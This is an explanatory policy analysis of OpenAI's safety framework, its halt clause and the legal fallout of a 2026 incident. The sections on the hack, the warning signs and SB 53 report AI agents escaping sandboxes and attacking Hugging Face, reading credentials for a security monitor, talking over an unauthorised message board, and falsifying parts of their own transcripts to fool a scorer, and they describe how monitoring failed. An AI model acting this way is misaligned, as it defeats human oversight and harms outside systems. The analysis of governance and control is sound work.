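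On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI had also trained the internal research model behind the July hack to be persistent. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra also showed more deception in tests.

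OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that the company will give up a planned product over a model's conduct, even without a new finding about the model's capabilities. The decision was about release, so it isn't an example of OpenAI applying the halt clause. In November, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The rewrite of the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios reported that the company was already rewriting the framework, and said most of it dated from 2023. The general approach does date from then, but the halt clause and the current version of the zero-day test date from April 2025.

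No new version of the framework is publicly known as of early December 2026, so the Critical level and the halt clause remain as they were during the hack. OpenAI had written that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it published no update before designating or releasing Astra. Given that wording, this was more a failed expectation than a broken promise. OpenAI did promise to review the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to produce changes.

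OpenAI has since described parts of what might replace the current rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this, but did not say whether that would be the next version of the Preparedness Framework.

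Under the halt clause, development continues until a model reaches Critical. If safety cases were required, each major run would need a written justification before it went ahead, whatever the model's level. That would deal with much of the dispute about triggers. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and the September escape showed that one wrong assumption can undermine an entire safety case.

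The company's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes more concrete controls. According to EconoTimes's summary, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also order a job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

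OpenAI had introduced a related rule for staff in August. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which the halt clause doesn't clearly do. But because these rules respond to what a model is caught doing, they offer less protection against a model that has become dangerous without yet setting off an alarm, which is the danger capability levels were meant to catch.

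The halt clause applies "until" OpenAI has specified standards for Critical, a limit that became visible only after Astra. Once the company has specified them for cybersecurity, later models can reach that level without triggering a halt. By 18 November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity, according to a headline summary on EconoTimes. The constraint on such models is now the requirement for adequate safeguards during development and before release.

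The clause could still matter in the other two categories. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical, where the framework would again require a halt. Deciding what counts as development would be even harder in that category, because a model that reached Critical might be doing much of the development itself.

### Anthropic's retreat and the problem of competitors

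Anthropic once made a comparable commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face hack. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, that "could result in a world that is less safe".

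Anthropic weakened the wording of its promise before the hack tested such promises, while OpenAI kept its wording and then had to act under it. OpenAI's approach gave outsiders a commitment to hold it to. Anthropic's was more candid about what the company would do under competitive pressure. In June, Anthropic also called for a global pause in AI development, which would avoid the problem of one company stopping alone.

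OpenAI has moved towards a similar view. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting less than two weeks after Astra's release. At the time, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI also said in a policy statement that it would argue for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

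Altman, Brockman and OpenAI later made a more specific proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. It would set a series of limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before passing each one. That would be stricter than the halt clause, which ends when OpenAI has specified its standards. But the proposal doesn't define the first limit, and it depends on competitors agreeing to the same rules.

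The argument about competitors is stronger for releases than for development. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, withholding another one may do little to protect the public. But if a model escapes during testing, the company that ran the test causes the harm. A pause by OpenAI alone would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, and more caution by OpenAI's rivals would not have helped.

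## The earlier dispute over safeguards at the High level

Some of the experts who spoke to *Fortune* in July also doubted that OpenAI had properly put in place the protections against misalignment that its framework requires, Nolan reported. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. This criticism applies even if none of the models was at Critical, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the framework requires these protections when the company uses such a model widely in-house.

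OpenAI had faced the same accusation over a different model in February 2026, and had answered that the model lacked Long-range Autonomy, the ability to act alone for long. Johnston thought OpenAI could no longer give that answer after the hack. He said the model behind it "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

### What High requires

For models that reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", in addition to its usual security and release safeguards for that level. The High entries for biology and AI self-improvement don't include this requirement. OpenAI probably included it for cybersecurity because it fears that a model good at hacking could get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring.

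An appendix lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough:

- The model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It applies human values reliably, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions and stop harmful ones.
- The system around it leaves it no means of doing harm.

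For each plausible route to severe harm, at least one of these claims must be true. OpenAI's examples of suitable safeguards include limits on internet access and a second AI that supervises an agent's actions. The company calls these illustrations and doesn't promise to use any particular one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first launch of a model it was treating as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed the cut-offs on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that level out.

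The document describes the safeguards against malicious users at length. In it, OpenAI openly acknowledges that it had done much less about misalignment. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of coding agents for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way required for an adequate Safeguards Report, the framework's formal account of a model's protections.

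OpenAI then explained in a note why it didn't think the framework required these safeguards. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring them for any internal deployment of a model at High. It said it had meant to require them only when a model has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" Long-range Autonomy.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards, and therefore of breaking SB 53, a California law that holds large AI companies to their own published frameworks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

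Calvin, who criticised OpenAI again in July, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She reports that Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. She points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and released the model.

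### Which reading fits the framework

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the High entry for cybersecurity, but in the column that describes risks, where they introduce the sentence about models that could get around sandboxes or monitoring. The requirement is in the column on safeguards. Its only condition is that the internal deployment be large-scale, and that column does not mention autonomy.

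OpenAI has a better argument based on the rule's purpose. The sentence about sandboxes describes the only risk in that entry that comes from the model itself, and describes it as arising when the model also has Long-range Autonomy. Safeguards against that risk would achieve little if the model couldn't act alone for long.

The framework's separate entry on Long-range Autonomy also supports OpenAI's position. The entry suggests requiring a misalignment safeguards report if the model is also High or Critical in any category, which combines the two conditions as OpenAI says it intended.

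The appendix favours the critics' reading, however. It treats a lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the requirement, and suggests, as evidence, tests showing that the model can't act autonomously. This would mean OpenAI has to make the case that a High model lacks autonomy or rely on one of the other four claims, whereas on OpenAI's reading it doesn't have to make any case until there is evidence that the model is autonomous.

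The difference mattered in February because OpenAI admitted it had neither robust tests nor a set threshold for Long-range Autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a command line.

The other evidence in the system card was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an Irregular test of whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

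OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because nobody had shown otherwise. Had it applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

The critics' reading therefore fit the text better, though OpenAI may well have been truthful about what it meant. OpenAI promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but the 2025 wording was still in force in July.

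### Why the hack reopened the question

The hack closely fits the definition of Long-range Autonomy. The framework's example is a cyberattack, and the agents carried one out over several days with nobody directing them. The definition is about the model, and the agents could continue one another's work, so it matters little whether any single agent kept going for that long. According to Greenblatt, for example, the agent that set up the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget.

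In its technical report, OpenAI advised other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks "require continuous human direction". That advice would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the model behind the hack lacked Long-range Autonomy.

OpenAI's answer from February therefore doesn't work for the internal research model, which was presumably at least High because it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The hack is weaker evidence about the autonomy of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents mostly used what others had found. But OpenAI had reported on 9 July that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions that users hadn't asked for, although it rarely did.

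The hack also exposed a practical weakness in OpenAI's reading. If the safeguards depend on autonomy, OpenAI has to be able to detect autonomy before the model uses it to cause harm.

### Whether a test is "large-scale internal deployment"

OpenAI could also argue that the requirement covers only "large-scale internal deployment" and that the agents were taking a test. The framework defines neither "large-scale" nor "deployment". Few employees used the internal research model, and OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym partly to find out what safeguards a later deployment will need.

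But the number of employees is an odd measure of scale when the danger comes from the agents. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and they could reach a service that much of OpenAI's other research relied on. A model is at least as likely to attack the systems around it during a hacking test as when helping an employee write code.

OpenAI also didn't have to remove every safeguard to get a meaningful result. Refusals and classifiers would have lowered the models' scores, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff would not. OpenAI has since accepted this in practice and now requires such monitoring in all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

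The requirement probably doesn't cover tests, given the ordinary meaning of "deployment", so the hack doesn't show that OpenAI broke it. The experts' charge applies more naturally to OpenAI employees' everyday use of High models. OpenAI says that before the hack its monitors covered "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use. It is unclear whether this monitoring had improved enough since February to meet the framework's standard.

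The defence would fail if the internal research model was at the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. The answer to the experts' first question therefore affects the answer to their second.

### High with autonomy, or Critical

OpenAI could also cite the High entry in reply to the claim that the hack showed a Critical capability. It could say that a model able to get around sandboxing and monitoring is the danger that entry describes, and that the halt clause therefore didn't apply.

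This explains the escape from the test environment well. It explains the attack on Hugging Face less convincingly, because breaking into another company's live systems raises the separate question of whether the model could pass the novel-attack test. A model at Critical could presumably escape from a sandbox too, so an escape is consistent with either High or Critical.

The reply also makes the missing safeguards harder to excuse. If the hack was the danger that OpenAI described at the High level in April 2025, the company had fifteen months to prepare for it. OpenAI repeated the warning in February, when it wrote that a model with enough autonomy and a tendency to sabotage internal research "could plausibly succeed" and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards for internal use.

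On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Reading those credentials is less serious than using them to disable the tool, but it is a step towards the loss of oversight OpenAI had warned about.

### The warnings before the break-in

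OpenAI had focused its reasoning monitors more on employees' use of coding agents than on research work, although they also covered many training runs. The monitors did not cover the July tests, but staff still saw several signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face.

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to.
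- **27 June:** Staff let the ExploitGym run continue after a security alert led them to its agents.
- **5 July:** After agents had knocked out the package service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

On 27 June, more than a week before testing restarted, responders recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July didn't know that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Responders repaired the flaws they had found, and the company resumed testing without having dealt with the agents' behaviour.

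OpenAI's framework promises that if the company finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The appendix on misalignment gives "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. The evidence staff saw in late May seems enough to call for a review. OpenAI could object that this promise is also about deployments, but that would be a poor reason to ignore evidence that agents were getting out.

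The company has accepted some of the blame. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a post published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI found that its August monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence that the agents' reasoning contained signs a monitor could detect. It is weaker evidence about what the early July monitors would have done, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the hack to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the finding, and the agreement for METR and Redwood Research's investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

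An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts may therefore matter as much as the wider monitoring.

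## Whether the promise is legally binding

In February, Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's safety commitments "legally binding under California law". In the July article that quoted the experts, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. The descriptions may differ because OpenAI published a second framework in May, which it wrote for regulators and which left out the halt clause. Nolan was therefore probably right about the Preparedness Framework in July, although California has other ways to hold OpenAI to what it tells the public.

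### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its stricter duties apply to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The requirement to comply makes following the company's own safety policy a legal duty. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could become catastrophically dangerous and the risks of using models internally.

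SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise. It doesn't set risk thresholds or require companies to halt development when they reach one. A company that never promised to halt can't violate SB 53 by continuing, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether it is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of deaths.

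Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a long halt would cost OpenAI.

### Why the hack slipped past the reporting rule

California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Hugging Face hack didn't qualify because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

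The hack does not fit three of the law's four kinds of incident, because those require death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. The hack injured nobody, and nothing public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

But KQED describes the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion applies only to the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This kind of incident doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The law excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company.

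It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. KQED was writing in July, when little was known about the agents' behaviour. A month later, Greenblatt and colleagues reported that agents had developed ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts, which OpenAI relies on, along with other records, to find out what its agents did. However, the agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored them. One could argue that OpenAI had to report this, but KQED's conclusion still seems more likely to be correct.

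OpenAI may have reported the incident to the state anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of these reports, but only from January 2027.

KQED also asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, what would happen if a foreign state had carried out the same attack on purpose. He thought the United States would probably treat it as espionage and a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen to break into Hugging Face.

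State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that his work on AI wasn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier AI bill. He signed SB 53 after lawmakers softened it in response to industry opposition.

### The framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators

On 28 May 2026, six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself as OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

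| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on severe risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Top level for hacking | Critical | Tier 3, in almost identical words |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Agents that substantially advance capability, and models that could pose a severe risk before release | "In some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
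| If the risk is too high during development | Halt until OpenAI has specified standards, then continue only with adequate safeguards | No halt clause; OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable |

#### Cyber risk

Tier 3 contains the zero-day and novel-attack tests. OpenAI added examples that the Preparedness Framework lacks, including "self-directed campaign orchestration", adapting to hardened defences, and sustaining operations without human intervention. Because OpenAI wrote these examples before the hack, they are better evidence of what it meant by Critical than anything it wrote afterwards. The July agents ran their own campaign for days and kept trying when defences stopped them, so the examples mostly support the experts.

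The examples for Tier 2, which corresponds to High, weaken one of the better arguments for placing the internal research model at Critical. They include "technical novelty in the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and short, aggressive campaigns. If a model at High can find new flaws in novel ways, a new zero-day may not be enough to make a whole operation novel.

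OpenAI also says that in the past, when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it. Under that practice, it would have treated Astra as Tier 3 from 7 August, when it said it couldn't rule out Critical. But OpenAI gives this as an example of past caution and doesn't promise to do the same every time.

#### Internal use

The governance framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. SB 53 is broader, requiring a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI seems to have limited its coverage of internal models to the law's example.

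Even so, the internal research model can fairly be described as getting around oversight, so the hack is one of the easier cases in which to argue that the document applies. The model would also have to exceed 10²⁶ operations, a condition the Preparedness Framework doesn't have. It probably did, since OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Halting

The closest thing to a halt clause is a sentence under which OpenAI "may" approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the model's remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI should withhold approval if the risk is unacceptable. But the only consequence OpenAI spells out in that case is that it won't deploy the model without further safeguards.

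OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, which makes the rule hard to enforce. But it promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer be valid. An attorney general could demand those documents, and could more easily prove that a document was missing than that OpenAI's judgement was wrong.

### Whether breaking the halt clause would break SB 53

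Breaking the halt clause would probably not violate SB 53 by itself. The law requires OpenAI to follow its frontier AI framework, and the document OpenAI designated as that framework doesn't contain the clause. There are two exceptions.

A court could decide that the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework the law requires of OpenAI, whatever the company calls it. The law defines a framework by its function, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. But the law requires "a" framework, and OpenAI has clearly identified which document that is. Companies would also have less reason to publish stricter policies of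 their own if every such policy became enforceable.

The state could instead use the ban on misleading statements, which covers a company's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever it makes them. OpenAI could break the law by assuring the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring the halt clause. Breaking the promise wouldn't necessarily make it a false statement, since OpenAI may have meant it at the time. The good-faith exemption would also be a strong defence, because the clause is so vague about when a halt starts and what must stop.

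In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, treating the Preparedness Framework as the binding document. If that was correct, the halt clause had legal force from January until May, shortly before the hack. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. In its announcement, OpenAI explains that the new document addresses specific regulatory obligations, but doesn't mention the halt clause. There is no public evidence that OpenAI wrote the document to escape the clause, and OpenAI had a separate reason to write one because of the European code.

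KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI hasn't changed the wording of its halt clause since April 2025, so the most significant weakening since then may be to the clause's legal status.

Even so, a July case would not have been easy. The state would have had to prove that a model had reached Critical risk and that OpenAI kept developing it, but OpenAI had shut down the internal research model within days of discovering the hack.

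A case about monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI states in the governance framework that its "environments are continuously monitored", but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover the July tests. OpenAI could answer that the passage is about protecting model weights and other assets from theft, and that its security systems did raise an alert about the agents on 27 June. Still, the case would concern a document that the law clearly covers, and it would not depend on whether any model was at Critical.

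### What European law adds

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The requirement for a written safety framework comes from the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show it some other way. Nolan wrote that the Act has made a policy like the Preparedness Framework mandatory for frontier AI companies since August 2025, which is roughly right but leaves out the role of the code.

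OpenAI follows the code, so in practice it must have such a policy. That policy is the Safety & Security Framework it maintains for the code, not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the governance framework as the public summary of this separate Safety & Security Framework.

The code comes closer to requiring a halt than SB 53 does. Companies that sign it commit to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI's sentence about approving "continued development" probably comes from this commitment. The company still makes the judgement, but a regulator can now challenge that judgement.

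The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the hack. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI already had duties under the Act in July, but the Commission couldn't yet fine it for neglecting them. The Commission may find it easier to pursue later failures, such as the escape from a training environment in September.

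The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exclusion covers tests like ExploitGym. Their argument is stronger for the internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to sell, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month. But the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks from developing a model, and that part of the duty would mean little if the exclusion covered all development.

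### What the authorities have done

Officials have mostly relied on laws older and broader than SB 53. The table lists the main actions involving OpenAI's escaped agents or its safety incidents more generally.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Legal ground | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states | Consumer protection and data privacy | Letter demanding that OpenAI preserve records and stop certain tests |
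| By early September | California's attorney general | Consumer protection, data security and other state laws | Investigation, followed by a subpoena |
| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| December (planned) | European Commission | EU AI Act | Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic |

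As far as is publicly known, none of these actions is based on the Critical threshold. The authorities are asking whether OpenAI controlled its tests and was honest about them, and they can pursue those questions whatever level the models had reached.

#### The letter from 15 states

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the August letter to Altman, which California did not join (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The signatories wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and that its inability to control its products could put their citizens at imminent risk. In her office's press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird also accused the company of playing down the breach.

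In their letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They didn't ask it to stop developing the models, which is what OpenAI had promised to do at Critical risk. If OpenAI had complied in full, it would have lost some of the tests that could show whether a model was at Critical, including the kind that days later raised the possibility that Astra was.

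The attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve everything about the "pre-release model" and any internal review of the hack. That would include any record of what the Safety Advisory Group concluded about the model's risk level.

#### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI because he had helped clear its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. Among other things, the agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report in which Bonta said his office had been involved since the start of the incident. For the wider industry, he named laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights as his concern.

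At the end of September, the California Attorney General's office subpoenaed OpenAI. Its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The state sued OpenAI in November. In the Attorney General's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring.

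The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks penalties and a court order. Its heading cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. This accusation is close to the subject of the halt clause, but the paragraphs don't name the policies or mention the Critical level.

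If the policies include the Preparedness Framework, it may not matter that the framework is voluntary. California's unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices, and a company can deceive people with a promise that no law required it to make. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. Bonta argued that companies must have proper safeguards when they build or test something that can hurt people, "whether it's a car or a toy" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

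The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. It complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

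Four days before California sued, four nonprofits brought a private case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July hack and relies on the same unfair competition law. A private group couldn't have sued for penalties under SB 53.

#### The FTC and the European Commission

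The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The halt clause could be relevant here too, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It hasn't publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the clause.

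The European Commission reportedly asked both companies in the autumn how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. A Commission investigation is the most likely of these actions to examine how OpenAI decides that a model's risk is acceptable, because European law requires the company to make that decision.

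### The gap over internal models

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the hack exposed a blind spot in AI policy. She wrote that the public knew about it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell the public or even a government body.

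Toner blamed a focus on release dates. The White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies widely released their most advanced models, but companies use those models internally before releasing them. She compared AI developers with chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where regulators oversee what happens inside as well as what leaves the building.

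She proposed that companies test their best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, using the tests they now run before a release. In the longer run, governments could copy the "resident examiners" who work inside major banks, or the graded protection levels that biologists use for dangerous material.

Toner slightly overstated the gap. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. But the developer writes the summary, the state keeps it confidential, and nobody outside the company has to test the models. Regular tests with published results would have been more useful in this case, because they might have shown what level OpenAI gave the internal research model.

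However, OpenAI's models escaped during the kind of capability test she proposes, so more frequent testing could create more opportunities for escape unless companies also contain and monitor the tests better.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require something similar. Its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and should set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

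This was a change of position, because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lawmakers adopted a much narrower version, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

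Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI from competition by raising costs for smaller developers, but he accepted that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had itself warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb the cost of regulation.

His objection depends on whom the new rules would cover. If California kept SB 53's thresholds for revenue and computing power, the extra cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals.

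Mandatory monitoring would address a failure that occurred in July, but it would not by itself require a company to act on an alarm. OpenAI let the ExploitGym run continue after the alarm on 27 June.
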